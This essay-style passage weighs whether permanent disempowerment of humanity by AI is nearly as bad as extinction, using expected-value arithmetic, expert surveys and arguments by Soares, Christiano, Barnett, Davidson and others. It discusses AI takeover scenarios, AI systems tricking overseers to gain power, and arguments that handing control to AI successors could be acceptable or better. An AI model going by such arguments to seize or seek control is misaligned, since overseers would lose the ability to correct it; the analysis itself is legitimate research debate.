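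People who fear extinction mainly because it would destroy the future already accept much of this list. They think that the future is likely to be good, that unlived lives matter and that we can weigh chances by expected value. To conclude that disempowerment is as bad as extinction, they must also believe that humanity wouldn't regain control and that little of value would happen without it. Most of the disagreement among people who worry about the long-run future is therefore likely to be about these two claims. If humanity regained control after 500 years and lost nothing else, the loss would be small. The loss would also be small if AI successors (AI systems that shape civilisation in place of humans) created a future nearly as good as the one humans would have created, however long they stayed in charge.

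The human-led future has to have positive value, since otherwise there would be nothing to lose. That value is also the standard for judging what AI successors achieve, so someone who expects humans to waste most of their opportunities should set a lower bar for AI successors than someone who expects humans to use those opportunities well.

Whether we count the lives of people who would never be born matters more for judging how bad disempowerment is than for judging extinction. If a disaster killed all of the roughly eight billion people alive today, almost everyone would call it one of the worst things imaginable, even if they gave no weight to future generations. Comfortable disempowerment kills nobody. If we leave out the people who would never be born, we are comparing the death of everyone with a loss of self-government among people whose lives otherwise go well. Many people would think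 that loss serious, but few would think it nearly as bad. Someone who holds a person-affecting view could consistently treat preventing extinction as an urgent priority and worry much less about disempowerment.

The argument uses expected value because we don't know what would follow a loss of control. Humanity might recover, and AI successors might do anything from filling the galaxy with happy beings to creating nothing that matters. To average over these possibilities, we need a probability and a value for each, and nobody has measured either. If reasonable estimates of the value of what follows ranged from below zero to well above that of the human-led future, disempowerment might be worse than extinction or better than humans staying in control. The conclusion that it is "nearly as bad" as extinction depends on narrowing that range.

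None of these premises says that disempowerment is likely. Dung's argument is about likelihood, and has four premises of its own:

- it is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100;
- if it is possible, incentives and failures of coordination will lead people to build it;
- because aligning AI with its designers' goals is hard and many groups might try to build it, somebody will build a powerful system with the wrong goals;
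- because disempowering humanity would help with many such goals, the system will try to do so.

Someone could accept all of Dung's premises but think the result would be quite a good future, or could think the result would be as bad as extinction but very unlikely. Bales and colleagues report that in 2022 Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%. Bales is more sceptical, and guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably and that people will act to reduce the risks. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and calls the case for expecting this speculative.

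### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can show how much each premise contributes. Suppose that if humans stay in charge, there is a 30% chance of a future worth 100, a 30% chance of a future worth 30 and a 40% chance of a future worth nothing. The baseline expected value is 0.3 × 100 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 39. Extinction would be worth 0, so all 39 points would be lost.

Suppose AI systems take control and treat humans well, but use nearly all the future's resources for things of no value. The comfortable human lives make this future worth 2. The table compares it with two less pessimistic cases.

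| What follows the loss of control | Expected value afterwards | Points lost | Share of the baseline lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable disempowerment forever | 2 | 37 | 95% |
| Comfortable disempowerment, with a 10% chance of returning to the baseline | 5.7 | 33.3 | 85% |
| AI successors who create a future worth 15 | 15 | 24 | 62% |
| Extinction | 0 | 39 | 100% |

In the second row, the expected value is 0.1 × 39 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.7. A return to the baseline is worth 39, not 100, because it puts humans back in charge with the same mix of good and bad prospects as before.

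All of these cases are existential catastrophes if the loss threshold is 50%. If it is 90%, only extinction and permanent comfortable disempowerment count. A 10% chance of recovery is enough to bring the loss below the 90% threshold, as is any chance above about 5%. With the 50% threshold, the chance of recovery would have to be above about 47%. We therefore have to be very confident that disempowerment is permanent if "existential catastrophe" means losing nine-tenths of the future's expected value, but can be quite unsure if it means losing half.

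Whether a loss of control is an existential catastrophe also depends on the value of the future that follows. That future must be worth less than 3.9 with the 90% threshold, or less than 19.5 with the 50% threshold. AI successors who created a future worth more than 39 would be an improvement on humans by this measure. If AI systems instead kept people alive in misery, so that the future was worth −5, the loss would be 44 points, which is worse than extinction.

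These numbers also show why Greenblatt thinks the number of deaths matters so little for the long run. Suppose a takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction and otherwise leads to comfortable disempowerment forever. Its expected value is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so it removes 96% of the baseline. If everyone were certain to survive, it would remove 95%, so the 25% chance that everyone dies adds only about one percentage point to the loss. Some readers will see this as a reason to think the measure leaves out something important.

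Greaves's definition uses the probabilities from before the event, so the baseline should include the chance of disempowerment, which the figure of 39 leaves out. Adding a 20% chance of comfortable disempowerment lowers the baseline to 0.8 × 39 + 0.2 × 2 = 31.6. The takeover then removes 29.6 points, or 94% of the baseline instead of 95%. The correction makes a large difference only if disempowerment was already very likely.

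### What the surveys ask

No one can observe these probabilities, so people often use surveys of experts. The best known are by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. One question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer in 2023 was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, from 1,321 responses.

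AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). When AI Impacts combined this question with two differently worded versions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about a tenth of the researchers invited took part. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for researchers to invite.

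Other groups give much higher answers to similar questions. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a conference on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who go to such events are presumably more worried than most, so these figures are better evidence about who attended than about the risk.

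The AI Impacts results are good evidence that many AI researchers take an outcome of this kind seriously, but they don't show how likely the researchers think extinction is. When the 2023 results came out, news outlets reported in headlines that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounted. The headlines left out the half of the question about disempowerment. Someone who expects disempowerment only through a takeover, and who shares Greenblatt's guess that a quarter of takeovers cause extinction, could answer 5% while putting the chance of extinction at 1.25%.

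Some people do estimate the probability of extinction separately. In video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams were overrepresented.

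The AI Impacts question also can't be used to establish whether researchers think disempowerment is as bad as extinction. Respondents have to decide for themselves how severe disempowerment must be to count as "similarly" severe. Two researchers who agree about what will happen may still answer differently, because one thinks comfortable disempowerment would be harmless and leaves it out, while the other includes it and gives a much higher probability. The people who wrote the question put extinction and disempowerment together because they regarded them as comparable, so the answers aren't independent support for that view. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart analysed the 2023 survey and found that, depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

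The phrase "of the human species" may also lead people to leave out a seizure of power by a small group of humans. Yet Portfolio reports that in the latest survey, about 70% of researchers said that authoritarian regimes using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

A smaller survey in 2021, with questions directly about value, went to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. They estimated the probability that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons. The median estimate was 20% for a lack of technical safety research and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

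This wording is closer to the expected-value definition because it doesn't mention deaths or control, but people disagreed about what it meant. One respondent found it confusing because a future could be far better than the present and still be drastically worse than it might have been. They answered 20% to both questions as a compromise, and would have given a lower figure for futures that were terrible. The survey's organiser had intended the question about safety research to make a comparison with a world that put enormous effort into AI safety, such as ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years before anyone built advanced AI. That is a much higher standard than the baseline in Greaves's definition, which includes all the mistakes humanity is likely to make.

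The organiser and others also disagreed about how large a "drastic" loss had to be. The organiser thought that losing 10% of humanity's potential would qualify. Others pointed out that Ord leaves the threshold vague but thinks a catastrophe is existential only if very little potential remains. The organiser agreed that a number would have been useful, but said the exact threshold didn't matter for anyone who thinks that AI failures almost always destroy at least 98% of the future's value. It does matter for someone who expects AI successors worth 15 on a baseline of 39, because that person might be sure that AI will take control and still not know whether to answer 0% or 100%.

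## How much value a future run by AI systems could hold

In the worked example, comfortable disempowerment was worth only 2 because the AI systems used nearly all their resources for things of no value. If AI successors put their resources to better use, much of the future's value could survive even if humanity lost control forever. Guesses about how much value they would create range from almost nothing to more than humans would.

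### Being conscious and wanting good things

An AI civilisation might have value because the AI systems had good lives. On many views this requires them to be conscious, since something with no experiences can't be happy or miserable. Matthew Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that sophisticated AI would probably be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived before complex animals appeared. If consciousness evolved more than once, it is probably not a rare accident. Barnett adds that most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a machine could also do.

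But octopuses and humans both evolved as animals, and AI systems might not need what animals needed. In the discussion of *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, one participant doubted that AI systems would become conscious unless somebody aimed for it. A system that can redesign itself and work out that it should protect itself may gain nothing from feeling pleasure or pain. Another participant replied that AI systems competing for scarce resources would face something very similar to evolution. We can't conclude much from either argument without a better theory of consciousness.

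An estimate can still include this uncertainty. An AI civilisation that would be worth 20 if its members were conscious and 0 if they weren't has an expected value of 14 when the chance that they are conscious is 70%.

A future run by AI systems could be good even if they weren't conscious, since unfeeling AI systems could create flourishing creatures, as in Greaves's case. Consciousness wouldn't guarantee a good future either, because a few conscious AI systems might use a whole galaxy for something that benefits nobody. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, therefore separates whether an AI deserves moral consideration from whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. He thinks what it wants matters much more for the long-run future. Whoever is in control decides how all the resources are used, and their own experiences may be a tiny part of the result.

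How AI systems came to power is evidence about what they want. If humans tested some systems for years and then chose to hand over control, those systems probably have better aims than ones that deceived their developers and seized it. An estimate of what carefully chosen successors would achieve is therefore weak evidence of what systems that seized control would achieve.

### Why human values may be a narrow target

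Nate Soares, who also works on AI alignment, expects a future run by AI to be worth almost nothing. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, he predicts that by default humanity will turn the reachable universe into a "valueless wasteland". He doesn't want to preserve today's values forever, and he hopes for conscious machines with desires and joys unlike ours and for children whose values would astonish him. But he worries that the AI systems we actually build won't care about any of this. In another post, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he argues that a mind that values good lives of every kind is unusual, and that we shouldn't expect to get one by accident.

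The argument starts with the many details of human kindness, including how long our patience lasts, what we count as cheating, and how we guard against people who only pretend to be good. Evolution selected for having descendants, and kindness happened to help in the conditions our ancestors lived in. A mind that came from a different process would differ in all those details, and the result might be nothing we would call kind. Christiano attributes a similar argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky, and takes it to imply that aliens have perhaps a 5% chance of being nice and machine-learning systems almost none.

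Christiano disagreed in the comments on Soares's post, arguing that humans care at least a little about what powerless creatures want, and that we are our only example of a species that can build a civilisation. One paraphrase of his argument was that we should start with about a 50% chance that the next mind able to build one will care too. The peculiarities of human history might lower that to 10%, but not to 0.1%. Soares replied that he doesn't think even humans care in quite this way. He might spend five dollars to give fish what they want, but not if he could instead spend it helping them grow into creatures that understand friendship. Another commenter pointed out that an AI with a trace of kindness might equally have a trace of cruelty.

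This exchange is mostly about whether humans would survive and has much less bearing on the value of the future. Christiano imagines a weaker species hoping that humans will leave it a trillionth of the universe's resources. That would be plenty to keep the whole species alive, but humans would still decide what happens to the rest. So Christiano could be right about AI systems' kindness to humans, and the future could still be nearly worthless. To defend his claim that the future would be a wasteland, Soares must also show that whatever AI systems do with everything else will have no value, not just that it will be strange to us.

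### Estimates between a tenth and a third

In 2018, Christiano guessed that we would recover about 25% of the expected value lost by building unaligned AI (AI that isn't trying to do what people want), because the AI's own projects might have some value. His estimate was tentative, and he said that more thought could lower it to 0% or raise it above 90%.

He calls an AI a good successor if handing it the world would be better than a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0, the successor's future must be worth more than 90% as much as the future with aligned AI.

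Christiano thinks a future run by some unaligned AI could be valuable. Suppose we simulated the Earth, let evolution run until it produced a civilisation, and then gave that civilisation control of the real world. Its members would be aliens to us, but much the same process would have produced them. If we would want aliens in our position to take a chance on us, the golden rule suggests that we should take a chance on them. He admits that this is a hopeless way to build AI in practice, but the example shows that an unaligned AI isn't necessarily worthless, provided we agree that the simulated civilisation would be worth something.

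The AI that companies are likely to build would have a different history. Christiano, quoted by Barnett, says that people who are relaxed about AI successors tend to think of them as our children, but that corporations are just as good a comparison. He says the machines that spread through space might make their own kind of art, or they might be an automated PepsiCo maximising profit. He would rather build an aligned AI even if an unaligned one would probably be a good successor, because people could then take their time and still hand over control later if that turned out to be right.

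In a later online exchange, one participant estimated that AI systems that seized power would achieve 10–30% of what the future would be worth under human control. The same person gave aliens 50–90%, with the reduction mainly because aliens might be sadistic or lack empathy. The participant ranked AI below aliens, even though developers train AI on human writing and try to give it good aims, because an AI takeover is itself evidence that those efforts failed. For example, developers might select systems for getting results, and in doing so reward the ones that were best at tricking their overseers.

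The other participant found it bizarre to trust aliens more than AI, and doubted that so much could be inferred from a takeover. Yet they valued unaligned AI built immediately at 15% as much as aligned AI built immediately, which falls inside the range they were disputing. But they cared mainly about people alive now and their communities, which is also why they gave aligned AI only 50% if it arrived a century later. Their 15% is largely a judgement about what present people would lose, so it can't serve as a second estimate of how well AI successors would use the galaxy.

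### Value that nobody aims at

Barnett argues directly that replacement by AI might be no loss. He considers the total view, on which an outcome's value is the total lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. On this view, it doesn't matter whose welfare it is. A human who wants a luxury watch and a conscious AI that wants another paperclip both have fairly arbitrary goals, and both may enjoy getting what they want. Barnett also expects unaligned AI to pick up many human concepts of value from human writing, so he doubts that its goals will be as alien as people imagine.

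He then questions whether humans would do better. Few people are total utilitarians and, apart from wanting children, most show little desire to add happy beings to the world. When humans do bring other conscious creatures into existence, they often do so for food. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Whether the machines that serve them are conscious would then depend on whether conscious or unconscious machines are cheaper to run, as it would in a civilisation of unaligned AI. He concludes that, on the total view, the value of aligning AI is very uncertain and plausibly close to zero. He still supports alignment work because it would benefit people alive now.

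This argument holds only if humans would put almost no effort into making the future good, because deliberate effort could achieve far more than accident. Christiano makes the related point that if you wouldn't be happy for an AI to achieve its goals, you probably can't rely on valuable experiences arising as a side effect, because nobody would be trying to produce them.

How much value would be lost if AI systems replaced humans depends on the share of resources humans would have deliberately used to create good lives. To use invented numbers, suppose a future that used all its resources this way would be worth 100, and one that created good lives only by accident would be worth 1. If humans used about 38% of resources this way, their future would be worth 39, and replacing them with AI successors who used none would lose 97% of that value. If humans used only 1%, their future would be worth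 about 2, and the same replacement would lose only half.

So if the successors make no deliberate effort, they come close to matching humans only when the human share is well below 1%. A share that low seems too pessimistic, since a future with anything like today's variety of people would probably include some rich and determined altruists. Barnett also suggests that conscious AI systems might come to care about conscious experience in general, as some humans do. But his case then depends on what the AI systems want, so the reasons for doubting that they would want good things apply again.

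The accidental value could also be negative, so a civilisation of anxious AI systems could be worth less than an empty universe. One reader of Barnett's post thought that AI systems would spend far more time producing things than enjoying them, and that fear and stress might be useful in a clever worker.

Some people would object to AI systems replacing humans no matter how well the successors lived. A participant in the discussion of *Why I am not a successionist* wants their descendants to exist, and sees no reason to think this preference has anything to do with what is right. That is a good reason to resist replacement, but it isn't a claim about how much impartial value the future would hold.

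### Which humans would be in charge

Realistic AI successors should be compared with the human control we would actually get, including its likely failures, rather than with ideal humans. *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* gives reasons for pessimism about the human record. For most of history, people cared little about anyone of another race or nation, and many societies admired conquest. But life has been getting better for most people, and technology makes it easier to treat everyone well. AI could disrupt this trend. Many people's preferences now steer society together, and the mixture is more reliably benevolent than a person picked at random, but powerful enough AI might let one sociopath decide everything.

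Humans might also abuse the AI systems they control. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that it would be extremely hard to avoid both creating dangerous unaligned AI and mistreating AI systems that deserve moral consideration. If human control meant billions of miserable digital servants, a future run by AI systems that treated one another decently could easily hold more value.

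*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares a seizure of power by AI systems with one by a person or small group using AI. Evolution favored humans who were selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life often still rewards this. Developers reward AI systems for appearing kind and honest, and can watch them much more closely than society can watch a person. Davidson therefore expects the average AI to meet human moral standards better than the average human.

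But the comparison depends on the kind of AI or human that would seize power. We know roughly what people value but much less about what future AI systems will value, so there is more room for an AI's values to be terrible. Davidson thinks an AI takeover would mainly be evidence that developers failed to make the AI obedient. They might still have succeeded in making it care about good things, and it might have taken over to pursue them. A human who seized power would probably be unusually self-obsessed, and might be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson also expects a human ruler to make more disastrous mistakes, unless the ruler listened to AI advice. On balance, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

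He calls this a rough note and raises a serious problem with it. Future AI systems may learn mostly from automated tasks such as programming, which reward finishing the job rather than being kind. He thinks such systems might waste large parts of the future but would still create a lot of value. That optimism assumes that rewarding AI systems for appearing kind makes them kind to some degree, but we should trust apparent kindness least in an AI that has just overthrown its developers.

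Even if Davidson is right, an AI takeover could be as bad as the expected-value argument implies. Suppose a human takeover leaves a future worth 5 and an AI takeover leaves one worth 10. The AI takeover still removes about three-quarters of a baseline of 39. His comparison affects the loss only if human dictatorship is a likely alternative. If the alternative to AI takeover were a 30% chance of human dictatorship and a 70% chance of a future worth 39, the baseline would be 0.7 × 39 + 0.3 × 5 = 28.8, and the AI takeover would remove 65% of that.

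*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) gives a much lower estimate of the value of a future under human control. Its pseudonymous writer guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of the best world, and that the world we would get by default under human control would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. People spend little time working out what would be best, and they often keep doing things they believe are wrong. AI systems that thought carefully about ethics might achieve the compromise or even the best world. If so, giving them control would make the future more than ten times as valuable, and humanity's disempowerment would be an existential eucatastrophe.

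The proposal is to plan a handover to AI systems that show no sign of hidden motives, reason well about ethics, remain willing to change their values, and have a record of good decisions on smaller matters. Like Christiano, Bentham's Bulldog worries about amoral, profit-seeking AI gaining control. The figures also depend on the best world being enormously better than an ordinary good one, which many people would dispute. But anyone who accepts them must also accept that most of the future's possible value is lost under human control too, which leaves much less for an AI takeover to destroy.

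### How the loss changes with the estimate

The table uses the same scale as before, with extinction at 0. It shows how much of the baseline is lost if human control is worth 39, and if it is worth about half that.

| Value of the future under AI successors | Change if human control is worth 39 | Change if human control is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% lost | 100% lost |
| 10 | 74% lost | 50% lost |
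| 20 | 49% lost | No change |
| 39 | No change | 95% gained |

Christiano's 25% is close to the row for 10 in the middle column. The range of 10–30% would put the value of the successors' future between about 4 and 12, so a takeover would remove between 70% and 90% of the baseline. Any loss in that range is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50%, but none exceeds a threshold of 90%. The loss would exceed 90% only if the future were close to Soares's wasteland.

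A value of about 10 can reflect uncertainty about how good the future would be. A person who thought there was a 75% chance that Soares was right, and a 25% chance that AI successors would do just as well as humans, would get an expected value of 0.25 × 39, or 9.75, which is a 75% loss. For the loss to fall to 50%, this person would have to give the successors a 50% chance of matching us. Doubts about Soares's argument therefore aren't enough to make a takeover acceptable when the baseline is 39. A person would also need considerable confidence in the successors, or a low opinion of what humans would do.

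### Whether anyone else would use the resources

These figures depend on the assumption that if humans and their successors don't use a galaxy, nobody will. Convergence Analysis mentions two ways this could be wrong. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after we are gone, as Bostrom suggested, or a civilisation from elsewhere might reach what would have been our part of the universe.

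If so, extinction loses less expected value than it seemed to, but an expanding AI civilisation might prevent anyone else from using the resources. Suppose there is a 50% chance that others would use them if we died out, and that they would create a future worth 20. Extinction from an asteroid then leaves an expected value of 10, a loss of 29 from the baseline of 39. (This ignores the chance that humans would die out early anyway.) Suppose instead that AI systems take over, keep every human comfortable, and fill the galaxy with things of no value before anyone else arrives. That future is worth 2, so the loss is 37, and by this measure the takeover is worse than the asteroid even though it kills nobody.

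The comparison also changes for better successors. If they created a future worth 20, the loss would be 19. That is 49% of the loss from extinction if nobody else could use the resources, but 66% if somebody might, which exceeds a 50% threshold.

Convergence Analysis judged that the possibility of other moral agents shouldn't greatly change how much we value reducing existential risk. That is right if the chance of such neighbours is low enough. At 5%, extinction leaves an expected value of only 1, and the comfortable takeover is slightly better again. With these numbers, the ranking changes at 10%, and no one knows whether the true chance is above or below that. How far the AI systems could spread also matters, since Soares expects his wasteland to stop at the borders that distant alien superintelligences defend.

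## How large the future is and how long a loss lasts

In the earlier examples, the value of 39 for a human-led future combined how good each century would be with how many centuries there would be. A longer future makes extinction a bigger loss, but it also gives people more time to regain control after disempowerment.

### Where the very large numbers come from

Most estimates multiply the number of people living in each century by the number of centuries. In 2013, Bostrom assumed that a billion people at a time would live on Earth for another billion years, which he considered conservative. That is ten million centuries with a billion hundred-year lives in each, or 10¹⁶ lives. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, because 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸.

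The numbers grow much larger if people settle other stars or exist as software. Bostrom made estimates of this kind in 2003. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, reports Bostrom's 2014 update of at least 10³⁵ possible lives for biological humans and at least 10⁵⁸ with digital people. According to *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, the biological estimate assumes that one star in ten has a habitable planet and that each of these planets supports a billion people for a billion years. The expansion of the universe limits how many stars anyone could reach.

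Newberry points out that these figures are estimates of how many people could exist, not how many we should expect. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate the expected number in *The case for strong longtermism*. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper gives the simplest version. If there is a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years (10⁷ centuries) on Earth, with ten billion lives per century, the expected number of future lives is 0.001 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁰, or 10¹⁴. Any real chance of space settlement or digital minds would raise this number.

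Newberry reaches the same figure for Earth by a different method. Fossil evidence suggests that the natural risk of human extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year, and mammal species typically last one to ten million years. A million more years with 11 billion lives per century gives about 10¹⁴ lives. Newberry tentatively estimates around 10³⁰ lives for the whole future, including lives in space and digital minds.

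### What a constant risk does to these numbers

A simple model shows how much these estimates depend on the risk of extinction in later centuries. Ord devised it, Adamczewski developed it, and David Thorstad used it in *High risk, low reward* to challenge the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

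**v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r**

If the risk is 10% per century, the future is worth 0.9/0.1, or 9 centuries, in expectation. This holds even if the Earth stays habitable for ten million centuries, because humanity will almost certainly be gone for most of them.

Suppose we can cut this century's risk by a fraction f but can't affect later risk. The probability of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r = f × v, which doesn't depend on the level of risk.

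Halving this century's risk raises the expected value of the future from 9 centuries to 9.5 if the risk is 10% per century, and from 99 to 99.5 if it is 1%. The gain is the same because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but less future to save, and these effects balance exactly. Removing all of this century's risk adds only one century.

Pessimism about risk looks like an even weaker reason to reduce it if we compare cuts of one percentage point instead of halvings, as someone might suggest because a large risk is harder to halve than a small one. Going from 20% to 19% adds a twentieth of a century, while going from 2% to 1% adds half a century.

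Assuming that later centuries are more valuable raises the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. Suppose value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one and the hundredth a hundred times as much. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half a present century if the risk is 20% per century, and 50 present centuries if it is 0.2%. *High risk, low reward* also considers permanently reducing the risk in every century by a tenth. If the risk starts at 20% and all centuries are equally valuable, this is worth only five-ninths of a century.

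Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, recalculated several well-known estimates with a constant risk. The table gives some of his results, which leave out digital minds.

| Scenario | Lives per century | Centuries | Lives with no catastrophe | Expected lives at 1% risk | Expected lives at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10⁹ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁶ | 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁹ |
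| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Solar System (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁹ | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10²⁵ | 10¹¹ | 10³⁶ | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁵ |

At a 20% risk, every scenario includes only four centuries' worth of people. The population figures for space are still enormous, but only because Thorstad generously spreads the population evenly over time, as if humanity filled the galaxy from the first century. At that level of risk, humanity would almost certainly die out before it spread far.

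### Three disputed steps in the arithmetic

In the paper, Thorstad identifies three mistakes in calculations like Bostrom's. One is to use the cumulative risk over the whole future when we can affect only the risk in nearby centuries. To save Bostrom's hundred million lives, we would have to raise humanity's chance of lasting a billion years by 10⁻⁸. That chance reaches 10⁻⁸ only if the average risk is below about two in a million per century. On the more pessimistic estimates of current risk, this seemingly tiny change could therefore require making the world about 100,000 times safer.

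The second mistake is to consider one danger and ignore the others. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. In their most favourable model, the spending saves a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5. If humanity also faces other dangers and the total risk is 20% per century, Thorstad calculates that the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the spending reduces risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100.

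Both objections are much weaker if later centuries are safe. If humanity survived this century, it would then probably have the long future Bostrom described, so reducing this century's risk by one percentage point would raise the chance of that future by nearly as much.

The third objection is to the assumption, made by Bostrom and others, that populations will stay close to the number their surroundings could support. People in rich countries have fewer children than this would require. Thorstad cites a projection by Geruso and Spears in which world fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. At that rate, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if no later catastrophe killed humanity off. Thorstad accepts that no one can predict birth rates over thousands of years, but it is at least doubtful that populations will grow as large as their surroundings allow.

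This objection applies much less to digital minds, because software could copy itself without anyone wanting children. That matters for disempowerment, because the largest estimates assume digital minds, and AI successors might create far more of them than humans would. If humans would have stayed on Earth and slowly declined in number, losing control can't prevent 10⁵⁸ lives from existing.

### Whether the danger will pass

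Defenders of very large estimates usually reply that the risk won't stay constant. Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has gained the power to destroy itself but hasn't learned to control that power. If we survive this period, risk might fall to a low level and stay there.

Reducing risk this century adds much more expected value if the risk later falls. Suppose the risk is 10% per century for two centuries and 0.01% afterwards. The safe period is worth 0.9999/0.0001, or 9,999 centuries, and the chance of reaching it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Including the two dangerous centuries, the expected total is about 8,100 centuries. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it from 90% to 95%, which adds about 450 centuries, compared with half a century if the risk stayed at 10% per century.

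Reducing existential risk now is worth a lot only if the dangerous period is short. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.01% per century afterward. The cut is worth 160 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries, 27 if it lasts ten, and only a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty. By analogy, he says that someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend should do a lot to survive it, but someone who faces that chance every day for a year might as well enjoy the time left.

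Thorstad doubts the reasons given for the time-of-perils hypothesis, which holds that the danger will pass soon. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, for example by becoming more patient and united. But at least two countries each have more than 15% of the world's people, and many have more than 5%. If one of these countries acted for all of humanity, it would be acting for at most twenty times as many people as it does now, and Thorstad thinks the hypothesis needs a far larger change than this would produce.

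Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model gives a more detailed reason to expect risk to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety, and risk should eventually fall towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis. However, risk in the model comes from consumption, while most pessimists worry about technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a device for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect one towards it. And countries may spend less on safety than the model implies they should, because each would prefer the others to pay.

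Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with about 1 in 6 from all causes. A colony on Mars might offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence. Colonies many light years apart would be safer, but founding them could take thousands of years.

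These are good reasons not to be confident that the danger will pass, but the hypothesis doesn't need to be likely to matter. Suppose we give it only a 10% chance, and otherwise expect the risk to stay at 10% forever. Halving this century's risk is then worth 0.1 × 450 + 0.9 × 0.5, or about 45 centuries. Newberry makes a similar point about humanity's lifespan on Earth. Dangers of our own making can take away at most the million years we might otherwise expect, while lasting safety could add hundreds of millions. (Whether small chances of very long futures should count for this much is a separate dispute about expected value.)

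Other dangerous periods might follow this one. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extended the model to include several of them, to measure time in years instead of centuries, and to let a reduction in risk last for any length of time. With his default numbers, a second dangerous period lowers the value of reducing risk now by only about a fifth. Assumptions about growth can change that value by a factor of millions. He also suspects that few actions reduce risk by much for more than about 50 years, because politics and technology change.

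Thorstad sets aside Bostrom's idea that AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. Such an entity would make the future safer, but if it were an AI system that humans didn't control, the future would be long because humanity had been disempowered.

### The amount lost and the share lost

If extinction risk stays at 10% per century, extinction now would destroy 9 centuries of expected value. If the risk will fall after two centuries, extinction now would destroy about 8,100 centuries, a loss 900 times larger. Both are existential catastrophes because the definition measures the share of the baseline that is lost, and extinction removes all of it in either case. High risk in later centuries shrinks the loss and the baseline together, so the share stays the same. Someone can therefore agree that an event would be an existential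 catastrophe and still think other problems matter more.

The same is true of disempowerment if the later risk of extinction doesn't depend on who is in charge. Suppose a century under AI successors is worth 2% of a century under human control. A takeover then removes 98% of the baseline, whether the baseline is 9 centuries or 8,100.

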